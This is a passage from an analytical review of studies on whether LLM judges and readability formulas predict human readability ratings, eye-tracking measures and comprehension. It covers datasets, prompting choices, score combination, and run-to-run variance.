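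Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling estimates what it would have been with perfect human ratings. With a ceiling of 0.83, the best model's correlation rises from 0.56 to 0.67, Dale-Chall's from 0.37 to 0.45 and Flesch-Kincaid's from 0.16 to 0.19. Noise in the ratings lowers every correlation in the same proportion, so it can't explain why the formulas do worse than the model. It also doesn't fully explain the model's disagreement with human raters, because even a correlation of 0.67 accounts for less than half of the real variation between summaries.

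Pooling the three experiments added another kind of noise to the human ratings. Readers who had never heard of the topic gave 60 percent of the ratings in the first experiment, 26 percent in the second and 49 percent in the third. Readers familiar with the topic tend to give higher ratings, so some summaries probably got higher averages merely because of the experiment they were in, a difference no judge could predict from the text.

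### Ten collections of summaries

Cachola and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 70B score the readability of ten collections of scientific abstracts, summaries and news reports, and compared its average scores for them with Flesch-Kincaid grades. No humans rated these texts for readability, so the scores can only be checked against the intended audience.

| Collection | Intended readers | Judge's average (5 = easiest) | Flesch-Kincaid grade |
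|---|---|---|---|
| Science Journal for Kids | Children | 4.40 | 8.4 |
| CDSR | General | 3.49 | 14.1 |
| SciNews | General | 3.37 | 15.0 |
| Eureka | Journalists | 3.21 | 14.9 |
| eLife | General | 3.18 | 11.9 |
| CELLS | General | 2.23 | 15.4 |
| PLOS | General | 2.06 | 15.4 |
| PubMed | Experts | 1.99 | 14.1 |
| SciTLDR | Experts | 1.86 | 15.7 |
| arXiv | Experts | 1.31 | 11.5 |

The judge's ranking fits the audiences well, with children's summaries first and the three expert collections last. SciTLDR ranks low even though its summaries are one sentence long, so the judge does not simply give short texts higher scores. PLOS and CELLS score barely higher than PubMed abstracts, and Cachola and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using PLOS and CELLS as examples of plain language. That may well be right, but the judge's scores are the only evidence for it.

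The science writer's Low summary of a paper about a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome shows how the disagreements arise. It names the condition, describes it as "a very serious lung disease" and gives the researchers' reason for wanting a new test. Readers gave it 4.05 on average and the five models gave it 4 or 4.5, while Flesch-Kincaid put it at grade 13.9. The models' match with readers is limited evidence of their skill, because the average rating across the dataset is about 3.8 and a judge that gave every summary a 4 would have done just as well here.

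The second text is a PubMed abstract about a bile acid, glycochenodeoxycholic acid, in patients with jaundice. Flesch-Kincaid puts it at grade 10, and the judge gives it 1 out of 5. The abstract first gives the acid's full name without explaining what the substance is, then calls it "GCDC", which the formula can treat as a short word. The headings "Introduction." and "Methodology." stand alone with full stops, so a program is likely to count each as a sentence. In the part of the abstract that Cachola and colleagues print, this lowers the average sentence length from about 15 words to 12 and the grade by roughly 0.7, even though both headings are long words.

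The arXiv grade is much harder to explain. It is lower than the grade for news reports written for the public, and lower than the grades of roughly 15 to 17 implied by the sentence lengths and Flesch scores of the NeurIPS abstracts. Something seems to have lowered it by about four grades.

Text preparation is one possible cause of the gap. The public version of this collection replaces formulas and citations with placeholder tokens, which a program may count as very short words. But if a tenth of the words were one-syllable placeholders, the grade would fall by only about 1.1, and placeholders would have to make up more than a third of the words to account for the whole gap. Faulty sentence splitting could explain it more easily, since a program that broke every 22-word sentence in two would lower the grade by 4.3. Cachola and colleagues used the Python package py-readability-metrics but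 did not test either explanation. Running the same package on the original abstracts, and a second package on the prepared ones, would probably show whether either is correct.

For now, the arXiv result is weak evidence against the Flesch-Kincaid formula, and it accounts for much of the disagreement between the formula and the judge. The rank correlation between the two is 0.33 across all ten collections and 0.68 without arXiv. They still disagree about several collections, PubMed and SciNews in particular, but far less than the headline example suggests.

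### A wider comparison with a different target

Belem and colleagues ranked 23 measures on each of five datasets by their Kendall's tau-b correlation with human assessments. Three versions of a Llama 3.3 70B judge had the best average ranks: 2.4 when it picked one of three levels, 3.2 when it did the same with five worked examples, and 2.4 when it gave a score from 0 to 100. Two smaller models trained to grade texts followed, at 4.2 and 6.2.

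The best traditional measure, a count of difficult words, has an average rank of 8.6. The best formula, the Automated Readability Index, has an average rank of 11.0, and Dale-Chall has 12.4. A count has an advantage over an average because it rises with the length of the text. In the dataset of explanations by GPT-4, people assigned longer explanations to higher levels, and counting all the words gives a correlation of 0.46, higher than that of any formula.

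Average ranks also hide how each measure does on a particular kind of text. The Automated Readability Index owes its position to the other datasets, since on the scientific summaries its correlation is only 0.07. The figures for those summaries are the ones that bear most directly on technical writing:

| Measure | Kendall's tau-b on the scientific summaries |
|---|---|
| Judge, three levels, five examples | 0.61 |
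| Judge, three levels | 0.57 |
| Judge, 0 to 100 | 0.56 |
| Dale-Chall | 0.37 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.32 |
| Coleman-Liau | 0.30 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 0.15 |

These results come from the same source as the first study, so they don't independently confirm it. Belem and colleagues split the science writer's summaries into 180 short texts, 60 at each level, this time including the High versions with sentences from the papers. They compared the judge's scores with each text's assigned level, not with a reader's rating, so the 0.61 reflects how well the judge recognizes the intended audience.

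In August and colleagues' first experiment, readers rated the High summaries 0.89 points harder than the Low ones. They rated the Medium summaries only 0.24 points harder than the Low ones, and that difference was not statistically significant. A judge that separated Low from Medium perfectly would score well on this dataset for detecting a distinction that made little difference to readers.

The statistic also favors judges that choose among three levels. With 60 texts at each level, a third of all pairs contain two texts from the same level. A judge that assigns the same three levels can reach a tau-b of 1. A formula gives almost every text a different score, so its tau-b would be only 0.82 even if it put the Low, Medium and High texts in perfect order. Dividing by that maximum raises Dale-Chall's 0.37 to about 0.45. The judges still score higher, but by a smaller margin than in the table.

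### Expert readers of technical papers

Neither comparison shows how well a judge would match researchers reading papers in their own field. For such readers, an undefined term may be no obstacle, and a definition may be a waste of time. August and colleagues saw a hint of this even among the public, where readers who knew a topic well skipped more sections of the Low summaries. A judge that follows its instructions and scores for "the general population" could agree well with Mechanical Turk workers and poorly with reviewers. The summaries were also short, at a few hundred words or about a thousand at most, so they can't show whether a judge would detect that a paper uses a symbol on page 3 and defines it on page 7.

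*Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026), a position paper on NeurIPS abstracts, accepts that its proposed readability threshold cannot rely on a single LLM judge and also calls for "calibrated human judgements". Peer reviews are an obvious source of such judgements, since some conferences ask reviewers to score presentation separately. Presentation is not quite the same as readability, but it is probably the closest thing that experts routinely score.

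The largest recent comparison of this kind is by Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*. They had four models review 7,083 submissions to ICLR 2024, a major machine learning conference. They also collected the human reviewers' scores, including those for presentation, but their main results concern the overall rating. For one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, the rank correlation with the reviewers' average was 0.38, and its ratings were on average 1.46 points higher than theirs. Telling the model to be as selective as the conference reduced that gap to 0.20 points but left the rank correlation almost unchanged at 0.39.

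Expert ratings are also noisy. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that the overall scores of two people reviewing the same ICLR 2026 paper correlate at only 0.18. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) finds similar agreement, between 0.16 and 0.19, on soundness and contribution. If agreement on presentation is about as low, a perfect judge would correlate at 0.42 with a single reviewer and 0.68 with the average of four. For a perfect judge to reach 0.9, each paper would need about 20 reviewers, as many as each Mechanical Turk summary had. DeepSeek's correlation of 0.38, with three to five reviewers per paper, is therefore better than it sounds.

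*A Scientific Claim Stability Framework for Evaluating MRI Morphometry Pipelines* (2026) had experts and two language models score 60 scientific claims from brain imaging on several qualities, including clarity. Both models rated the claims as clearer than the experts did, and they agreed with the experts less on clarity than ChatGPT did on plausibility. This fits the suspicion that model judges overrate well-formed sentences, but a single claim is very different from a paper.

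In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026), twenty researchers in natural language processing compared passages from papers in their field, mostly from introductions, with versions that GPT-3.5 had polished. They tended to prefer the polished versions for clarity, by a small to moderate margin (0.38 standard deviations), even though polishing generally made the words longer. A formula that penalizes long words would therefore tend to get these preferences wrong. A judge that rewards fluency might get many of them right, but one of the two statements used to measure clarity was "I read this text smoothly and fluently", so the study's measure of clarity was partly a measure of fluency.

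Miletić and Falk did not test any judges, but they have released their raters' preferences for 200 pairs of passages, which anyone could use to test one. With only two raters per pair, even a perfect judge would disagree with many of the individual answers.

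## How agreement changes with the text, the language and the prompt

The first evidence that a language model could beat the readability formulas without training on rated texts came from one English dataset, CLEAR. Trott and Rivière (2024), in *Measuring and Modifying the Readability of English Texts with GPT-4*, had GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mini rate its 4,724 excerpts from 1 to 100. The ratings correlated with the human scores at 0.76 and 0.74, respectively. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings accounted for 58 percent of the variation in human scores, against 36 percent for three word statistics combined (how common the words are, how concrete they are, and how early people learn them).

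Trott and Rivière also point out that two random splits of the human ratings correlate at only 0.63. If each split holds half of the ratings, it is noisier than the full scores that the models had to match, so the 0.63 doesn't show that GPT-4 judges readability better than a teacher. By the reliability formula given earlier, the full scores have a reliability of 2 × 0.63 ÷ (1 + 0.63) = 0.77. Even a perfect judge would then be expected to correlate with them at only 0.88, and GPT-4 Turbo came fairly close to that.

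Trott and Rivière tried only one rating prompt and cautioned that the result might not hold for other texts, readers or purposes.

### Fourteen datasets instead of one

In many cases, language models did not beat readability formulas. Grossman and Chen tested ten open models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, on 14 datasets in six languages. The texts ranged from single sentences to articles of nearly 800 words. They recommend Llama 3.1 70B for English and the multilingual model Aya Expanse 32B for other languages. With prompting similar to Trott and Rivière's, these two models beat the best formula on only six of the 14 datasets. Averaged over all 14, the models and the formula were about level, at 0.595 and 0.599 respectively.

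The judges lost on sentences in French, Hindi, Arabic and Russian. They also lost on all four datasets that contain several versions of the same text: news articles rewritten for language learners, encyclopedia articles rewritten for children (one dataset in English and one in French), and sentences that different programs had simplified.

Grossman and Chen's two changes to the method largely address these two weaknesses. Defining the levels of the scale in the prompt raised the correlation by 0.339 for Russian and by about 0.2 for the other three languages. Grossman and Chen suggest that the models have learned less about readability in those languages and so depend more on a definition. In English the definitions made little difference. They raised the correlation by 0.026 on medical sentences and lowered it by 0.026 and 0.059 on the other two datasets where the researchers could test them.

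Using the expected score instead of the most likely one improved results on all 14 datasets. It helped most when the task was to pick the simpler of two versions of a sentence, because both versions often get the same whole-number score and a tie counts as an error. On one such dataset, the judge with the earlier prompting chose correctly 32 percent of the time, which is below chance. Expected scores break most of these ties and raised accuracy by 23 percentage points. With both changes, the recommended models did better than with the earlier prompting on 13 of the 14 datasets.

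The language of the prompt may also matter. In *Classifying German Language Proficiency Levels Using Large Language Models* (2025), a model given an English prompt rated 46 of 50 beginners' German texts as lower intermediate. Switching to a German prompt reduced the average error only slightly, from 1.12 levels to 1.05. Adding examples to the German prompt reduced it to 0.47.

### Combining a judge with a formula

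Grossman and Chen call their mix of judge and formula, described earlier, LAURAE:

LAURAE score = c × (standardized judge score) + (1 − c) × (standardized formula score)

The weight c is the model's stated confidence in its rating, on a scale from 1 to 9, divided by 10. For example, if the model rates a text 1.5 standard deviations harder than average with a confidence of 8, and the formula rates it 0.5 standard deviations easier than average, the combined score is 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.1.

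| Dataset | Earlier prompting | Best formula | LAURAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR (school reading) | 0.725 | 0.517 | 0.735 |
| Cambridge (texts for learners of English) | 0.888 | 0.702 | 0.860 |
| MedReadMe (medical sentences) | 0.736 | 0.469 | 0.770 |
| ReadMe (English sentences) | 0.776 | 0.680 | 0.798 |
| ReadMe (Russian sentences) | 0.393 | 0.639 | 0.803 |
| OneStop (news articles at three levels) | 0.488 | 0.577 | 0.654 |
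| Asset (share of sentence pairs judged correctly) | 0.324 | 0.557 | 0.629 |

LAURAE beats the best formula on all 14 datasets and averages 0.74. Most of its lead over the earlier prompting comes from better prompting, since adding the formula to the judge improves the average by only 0.027. The confidence ratings contribute little because they hardly vary. They have a mean of 8.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so the formula nearly always gets about a fifth of the weight. When Grossman and Chen replaced each text's confidence rating with the average for its dataset, the results improved by 0.0007. A fixed split of 80% for the judge and 20% for the formula would probably work as well.

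The published figures also rely on some hindsight, because for each dataset the researchers used whichever formula agreed best with the human labels. A user without such labels could not know which formula that was.

Of the 14 datasets, the medical sentences are the closest to technical writing. *MedReadMe* (Jiang and Xu, 2024) collected readability ratings for 4,520 sentences, and Grossman and Chen used 1,140 of them. Even with the earlier prompting, the judge's correlation of 0.736 is well above the 0.56 that a similar model reached on scientific summaries. The formula's correlation of 0.469 is one of the lowest in the comparison.

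The judge may do better here partly because it detects jargon. Jiang and Xu found that adding one feature, the number of jargon terms in a sentence, significantly improved the existing formulas' correlation with the ratings. For English, Grossman and Chen tested only Flesch-Kincaid and the Automated Readability Index. Dale-Chall, which uses a list of easy words, might have done better.

It is also unclear how far the result extends to abstracts or papers. Single sentences are even weaker evidence than the short summaries of how a judge would handle a paper. The ratings also follow a scale made for language learners, and the fifth level of that scale covers complex texts both inside and outside the reader's specialty. A cardiologist and a fluent reader with no medical training could be at the same level and still find very different sentences hard.

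### Reasoning and worked examples

In LAURAE, the model gives its score before explaining it. In *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, Thieffry and Martinc (2026) tested whether judges do better if they reason before answering, or if the prompt includes texts with known levels. They used five open models with 9 to 30 billion parameters and four corpora: Newsela (news articles for US grades 2 to 12), OneStop, WeeBit (texts for children aged 7 to 16, in five age bands) and Učbeniki (Slovene textbooks for 13 grades). All four have assigned levels, not reader ratings.

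Reasoning helped only in models trained for it. Two of the five models, GLM-4.7-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, can either answer directly or first reason in a separate stretch of text. Turning this reasoning on raised Spearman correlation by 0.136 on average and quadratic weighted kappa by 0.186. Asking other models to write an analysis before the score raised the correlation by only 0.006. Having a model analyze the text in one call and score it in a second lowered it by 0.004.

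Longer reasoning may not increase agreement. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models mark answers to exam questions as right or wrong, and found the same accuracy at low and medium reasoning effort. This task differs from rating readability, however, and the questions came with the correct answers.

Examples also improved ranking, but nearly all of the gain came from the first example at each level. In Thieffry and Martinc's tests, the average correlation was 0.603 without examples, 0.646 with one per level, 0.640 with two and 0.634 with three. The first example raised the correlation by 0.080 for models that answered directly, but by only 0.016 for models with native reasoning. Further examples continued to increase the share of texts placed at exactly the right level.

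These averages combine datasets with opposite trends. On WeeBit, which has the shortest texts, correlation rose with each added example, from 0.553 to 0.642. On Newsela, it fell each time, from 0.797 to 0.751. A Newsela prompt with three examples per level contains about 30 whole articles, and some prompts ran out of room and cut off part of the text to be rated, which may explain part of the fall.

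Results for one larger model are just as uneven. Belem and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B the same five examples on all five datasets. Kendall's tau-b rose by 0.05 on CLEAR but fell by 0.06 on the explanations written by GPT-4, even though the examples came from the instructions that people had used to rate those explanations. A scale from 0 to 100 gave the best results on these two datasets, while a choice of three levels did better on the other three.

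Defining the levels in the prompt helped more in Thieffry and Martinc's tests than in Grossman and Chen's English tests. Leaving out the definitions lowered the average correlation of all four models, by between 0.013 and 0.133, and the drop appeared on every corpus. The layout of the prompt hardly mattered, with a difference of 0.008 between plain prose and a version with tagged sections.

### Why sentence length wins on Newsela

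Thieffry and Martinc then ran the complete corpora through the setup with the highest average correlation, which was Qwen3.5-9B with native reasoning and one example per level.

| Corpus | Chosen judge | Best formula or count |
|---|---|---|
| Newsela | 0.788 | 0.948 (average sentence length) |
| OneStop | 0.514 | 0.595 (average sentence length) |
| WeeBit | 0.719 | 0.649 (average sentence length) |
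| Učbeniki | 0.753 | 0.442 (SMOG, which counts long words) |

On Newsela, counting words per sentence works much better than asking the judge. Its editors rewrite each article for several grades, and shortening sentences is one of their main changes, so average sentence length comes close to measuring the editing itself. Sentence length reaches only 0.595 on OneStop, even though teachers also wrote several versions of each article there.

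The score of 0.788 may also be too low an estimate of the judge's performance on Newsela. In the full run, 19 percent of its Newsela answers were unusable, because the model ran out of space before giving a grade or the prompt was too long. The same model reached 0.889 without examples on a smaller sample with a more even spread of grades.

Neither number is a good guide to performance on research abstracts. Researchers do not normally aim for a sentence length that suits a particular school grade when they write abstracts, so a formula that does well on Newsela could do far worse on abstracts.

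### Right order, wrong level

Grossman and Chen tested only how well a judge's scores correlate with the labels or pick the simpler text. Thieffry and Martinc also tested whether a judge names the right grade or level, and doing well on one kind of test often did not mean doing well on the other. Their weighted F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, gives credit only when the judge names the exact level.

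| Judge and corpus | Spearman | Weighted kappa | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning, Newsela | 0.889 | 0.591 | 0.043 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Newsela | 0.810 | 0.426 | 0.014 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Učbeniki | 0.819 | 0.639 | 0.079 |
| Gemma 3 27B with two examples per level, Učbeniki | 0.884 | 0.849 | 0.194 |
| Gemma 3 27B, OneStop | 0.147 | 0.017 | 0.168 |

Both judges had a lower F1 on Newsela than random guessing would give (about 0.1), even though they put the articles in nearly the right order. Their errors must be systematic, such as grades that are consistently too high or too low, so a cut-off at a particular grade would sort many texts wrongly. In the Slovene results, a few examples in the prompt raised Gemma's kappa far more than its rank correlation, which shows that examples can correct much of this error.

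Gemma failed in a different way on OneStop, where it seems to have given almost every text the same level. Its F1 was 0.168, and a judge that always chose the same level would get 0.167, because the three levels are equally common. With one example per level in the prompt, Gemma's rank correlation rose from 0.147 to 0.572, so it could detect the differences but had not expressed them on the three-point scale without examples.

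*Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* also used Gemma 3 27B to track the readability of NeurIPS abstracts over time, with no examples and a whole-number scale from 1 to 5. Its prompt and texts were different, and Gemma's scores varied somewhat, but flat scores from a judge set up this way are weak evidence that readability stayed the same.

Judges can also be better at ranking texts than at scoring them when the target is a reader rating. In *Towards Empowering Consumers through Sentence-level Readability Scoring in German ESG Reports*, Schüßler and Prange (2026) asked native speakers to rate how well they understood sentences from companies' sustainability reports. They tested three small models as judges. Qwen 3 4B's scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.28 with the ratings, Gemma 3 4B's had 0.04 and Llama 3 8B's had −0.19. Qwen ranked the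 sentences slightly better than a much smaller model trained on such ratings, but its average error was more than twice as large, at 0.25 against 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

However, a small error on this dataset is weak evidence that a model grades well, because more than two thirds of the test sentences had the top rating. By the published counts, a program that gave every sentence the top rating would have an average error of 0.10, lower than either model's, but it could not rank the sentences.

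### Two runs, different scores

Even at temperature 0, a judge's scores can change from run to run. Thieffry and Martinc's chosen model rated the same 567 OneStop articles twice, because their sample was the whole corpus. The two runs used different hardware and different limits on text length. Without examples, 11.3 percent of the levels changed between runs. With one example per level, 23.1 percent changed, or about 130 articles.

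Thieffry and Martinc attribute the changes mainly to rounding. Different hardware can add the same numbers in a different order and get very slightly different results. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one ranks first, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ. A judge that reasons for hundreds of tokens before answering has many chances to diverge. They could not rule out an unrecorded difference in the prompts, but in either case a user who repeats a measurement may get a different result.

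The rank correlation with the assigned levels differed by 0.049 between the runs without examples and by 0.122 between the runs with one example. Many of the differences between prompts described above are smaller than that. The average gain from native reasoning is more reliable because it appears on all four corpora, but a gap of 0.05 between two setups on a single corpus could easily disappear on a second run.

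### What is known about current models

No published test of prose readability appears to include the leading models of late 2026. The newest large models tested are from 2025. Gruteke Klein and colleagues used them and got similar results with all four prompts. Thieffry and Martinc used some newer models, but these are much smaller. The figures in this section therefore describe older or smaller models, and the best current ones may well do better.

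Essay grading, a related task, gives some idea of what to expect. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 22 recent models grade school essays for quality from 1 to 6. The 18 open models bunched their scores in the middle, giving an average of 4.0 to essays that people had scored 6 and 2.15 to those that people had scored 1. Claude Fable 5.1 did better, with a weighted kappa of 0.75, about the same as between two human graders. But it graded only 50 essays, and the 95 percent interval runs from 0.59 to 0.85.

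The choice of scale also affects recent models. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had their ten models rate how positive or toxic sentences were. The scores were usually close to human ratings, but changing only the scale could shift a model's average by up to 0.93 points out of 7. The amount of detail in the prompt made almost no difference to ratings of positive and negative tone, but a clear difference to ratings of toxicity, on which people also agreed less. Readability ratings are probably more like toxicity ratings.

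The only readability test of a current frontier model uses program code. *Back to the Future* (Wang and Barr, 2026) compared GPT-6.1 Sol's ratings with human ratings in six datasets. The model's average rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.537, hardly better than the 0.528 of an older formula based on simple features of the code. The model's correlations ranged from 0.206 to 0.759, and on the dataset where it did worst, the formula reached 0.751. In that dataset, 121 people gave one short piece of code an average rating of 2.6 out of 5. GPT-6.1 Sol listed a one-letter variable name, unexplained values and an overlong line as faults, but gave the code 18 out of 20.

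## Whether scores predict how people read and what they understand

Reader ratings and assigned levels are opinions about a text. Gruteke Klein and colleagues tested readability scores against reading behavior, recording the eye movements of 638 adults as they read newspaper articles. Formulas and LLM judges both predicted reading ease poorly. There is less evidence on comprehension. In a large experiment at Google, people answered more questions correctly when a language model had simplified the text, but the results don't show whether an LLM judge could have predicted which texts would benefit.

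### Two versions of the same paragraph

The eye-tracking study used 162 paragraphs from 30 *Guardian* articles in the OneStop corpus, each in its original form and in a version simplified by a teacher. The simplified paragraphs average 97 words and their sentences average 17, compared with 120 and 21 in the originals. Each participant read 54 paragraphs, about half of them simplified, and answered a multiple-choice question after each one. Some participants also saw the question before reading the paragraph.

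The three main measures of reading ease were total fixation duration (the average time the gaze rests on a word, excluding skipped words), skip rate (the share of words skipped) and regression rate (the number of backward jumps per word).

The obvious test is to correlate scores with these measures across paragraphs. But people may read a paragraph about a familiar subject faster whatever its style, and the subject also affects the scores, through the length of its standard vocabulary for example. Gruteke Klein and colleagues therefore correlated two changes:

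change in score = score of the original − score of the simplified version

change in reading ease = average for readers of the original − average for readers of the simplified version

Suppose a judge rates one paragraph 20 points easier after simplification and another only 5 points easier. If the judge is right, simplification should help readers more with the first paragraph. Comparing two versions of the same paragraph largely cancels out the effect of content, which is nearly the same in both. Most methods, especially the formulas, did better without this control, which suggests that part of their apparent success comes from differences in topic.

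### Surprisal

The study also tested simple properties of words, including length, frequency and surprisal. Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is after the words before it:

surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word, given the preceding words)

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand has about 10 bits. A text's score is the average surprisal of its words. The original OneStop texts average 5.01 bits and the simplified ones 4.77, which correspond to typical word probabilities of about 1 in 32 and 1 in 27.

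The probabilities come from a language model that is not prompted to rate the text. The main analysis used Pythia 70M, which has a thousandth as many parameters as Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers repeated it with 31 other models of up to 13 billion parameters and got similar results. Models that were better at predicting the next word were, if anything, slightly worse at predicting reading ease.

### Counting letters beats asking GPT-5

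The correlations below come from *Readability Formulas, Systems and LLMs are Poor Predictors of Reading Ease* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study with 611 readers. Fixations per word is the number of times the gaze stops on a word. First-pass gaze duration is the time from when the gaze first lands on a word until it first leaves it.

| Measure | Fixations per word, sentences | Fixations per word, paragraphs | First-pass gaze duration, sentences |
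|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Surprisal | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Coleman-Liau | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Word frequency | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Dale-Chall | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
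| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Lexile (a commercial system used in schools) | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

None of the published correlations is negative, even for Flesch Reading Ease, whose scale is reversed, so they apparently show only the strength of each relation, not its direction. A correlation could easily be chance if it is below about 0.07 for the 790 sentence pairs or about 0.15 for the 162 paragraphs.

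On sentences, GPT-5's scores have a correlation of 0.18 with how much simplification reduced the number of fixations, so they account for about 3 percent of the variation. Average word length accounts for 23 percent. As with reader ratings, noise in the eye movements cannot explain this gap, because it lowers all the correlations by the same proportion.

The judges did no better on the three main measures. Their correlations with total fixation duration range from 0.02 to 0.29 across all six judges and four prompts. On sentences, their correlations never exceed 0.09 for skip rate or 0.07 for regression rate. Most formulas also failed to predict regressions, the measure on which surprisal had its clearest lead.

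Coleman-Liau does well largely because it is close to a measure of word length. Changes in its score correlate with changes in word length at about 0.9. Coleman-Liau and Dale-Chall also agreed better than the other formulas with readers' ratings of scientific summaries.

The scoring method may have lowered the judges' correlations. The judges were prompted for a single number, so they may often have given both versions of a sentence the same score. Grossman and Chen's expected scores, which break most ties, might raise the correlations. Five of the six judges had higher correlations with fixations per word on paragraphs than on sentences, perhaps because ties are rarer among paragraphs.

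But changes in the judges' scores on sentences do correlate with one another, at 0.5 to 0.7, and with changes in Flesch-Kincaid grade, at 0.4 to 0.6. Their correlation with changes in surprisal is close to zero. The judges' scores and Flesch-Kincaid both seem to depend on something, possibly sentence length, that has little to do with how long readers look at each word. On NeurIPS abstracts, the judges' scores and the formulas show different trends. On news sentences rewritten by a teacher, they agree moderately well with each other but poorly with readers' eye movements.

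### What eye movements leave out

Simplification had only a small effect on reading, reducing the average time spent on a word by 12 milliseconds for native speakers and 32 for non-native speakers. Only 42 percent of the native speakers read the simplified versions significantly faster. Over a paragraph of 97 words, 12 milliseconds per word adds up to about a second. Cutting 23 words saves more, roughly six seconds at four words per second, but per-word averages leave out this saving. A judge might predict reading ease better where rewriting makes a larger difference, as it might for a research paper rewritten for the public. In line with this, the judges' correlations with total fixation duration on sentences were 0.05 to 0.10 higher for non-native readers, who gained more from simplification.

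All the texts were news articles, and all the readers were adults. Gruteke Klein and colleagues point out that eye movements also reflect interest, familiarity with the topic and reading strategy. Comparing two versions of the same paragraph removes much of their influence but not necessarily all, since a simpler version could also be duller.

The methods rank differently depending on which human measure they are tested against. *Surprisal Takes It All* (2025), the first version of the study, compared surprisal with the teachers' ease scores in CLEAR and found a correlation of only 0.43 in magnitude, while Trott and Rivière's GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.76 on the same corpus. Judges therefore predict teachers' opinions better than surprisal does, but they are worse at predicting eye movements. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the CLEAR comparison is between different texts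 and the eye-tracking comparison is between versions of one text. A judge can distinguish a story for eight-year-olds from an encyclopedia article and still be poor at detecting the effect of an edit.

Surprisal would be a risky replacement for a judge on technical writing. Language models can, almost by definition, easily predict conventional wording, so scoring text by low surprisal would directly reward part of the surface fluency that judges may also reward. Surprisal also reflects the predictions of a model trained on general text, not the expectations of a particular reader. A machine learning researcher expects "descent" after "stochastic gradient" and a newcomer may not, but the model assigns the word the same probability for both readers.

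People can also read a text quickly without understanding it, as the earlier passage about heads and keys illustrates. Gruteke Klein and colleagues cite three studies, including Vajjala and Lučić's, in which simplified texts were considerably easier for native speakers to read but hardly improved their answers to comprehension questions. The formulas' developers fitted them to comprehension data, so a formula that predicts eye movements poorly may still predict understanding well.

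### A comprehension experiment with 4,563 people

Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) measured understanding directly in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*. They randomly assigned people to read original texts, simplified ones or both. The 31 excerpts covered six areas: medical research articles from PubMed, biology, law, finance, literature and philosophy, and news about aerospace and computer science. After each text, participants answered two multiple-choice questions with five options each. The researchers wrote the questions without seeing the simplified versions, and excluded people with a background in the area they would read about.

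An LLM judge helped shape the simplified texts. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the originals using a prompt that other Gemini models had revised over 824 rounds. In each round, one model rated the readability of the rewritten texts from 1 to 10, and another checked for lost, added or distorted information. Each prompt's score was its average readability rating minus its average error score. The researchers had developed the readability judge using human evaluations of 129 pairs of texts.

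Readers of the originals answered 44.3 percent of the questions correctly, and readers of the simplified texts 48.2 percent, a gain of 3.9 points (95 percent interval 1.6 to 6.3). Each question had five options, so if everyone who did not know an answer guessed at random, the share who knew it rose from about 30 to 35 percent. The gain was about the same for people who could not look back at the text while answering.

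Most of the clear benefit came from the PubMed medical articles, where accuracy rose by 14.6 points (confidence interval 8.7 to 20.6). The gains were 5.5 points in finance, 3.8 in aerospace and computer science, and 3.5 in law. Guidroz and colleagues call these smaller gains significant, but the two smallest look doubtful. Each area had about 800 participants, so the margin of error is probably close to the six points for PubMed. The paper gives no figures in its text for biology or for literature and philosophy. The overall average gain of 3.9 points implies that accuracy in those two areas fell by about two points, which could easily be chance.

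The largest comprehension gain on any question, 38 points, was for an abstract about combined pulmonary fibrosis and emphysema, a lung disease. The rewrite explains both conditions in everyday words, splits four sentences into seven, and replaces "gas exchange is impaired" with a statement that the lungs cannot exchange gases properly. The Flesch-Kincaid grade, based on a hand count of syllables, falls from 18.6 to 10.1. Comprehension rose as the grade fell, but the rewrite is also 25 words longer and makes several changes at once, so this example cannot show which change helped.

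It is harder to say whether comprehension rose with the LLM judge's score. It probably did on average, since Google had tuned the simplifier to raise the score and readers of the simplified texts did better. But Guidroz and colleagues don't compare the judge's scores with readers' answers text by text, and the differences between subject areas suggest that the relationship is weak. The same simplifier raised accuracy by almost 15 points on the medical texts and apparently not at all in two other areas. The judge's scores may also have risen much more for the medical texts, which would make them a good predictor of comprehension. Others could check this because the researchers published all the texts and their rewrites, but with only 31 texts they couldn't distinguish a correlation below about 0.35 from chance.

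The experiment is only a partial guide to technical papers. The excerpts were short because a pilot had suggested that comprehension questions about long texts test people's ability to find the answer rather than their understanding. The computer science texts were news rather than research. Because the researchers excluded anyone with relevant training, the results do not apply to specialists reading in their own field. Klare's Air Force trainees who already knew the subject gained little from an easier style, and the same may be true of machine learning researchers reading NeurIPS abstracts.

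### Feeling that one has understood

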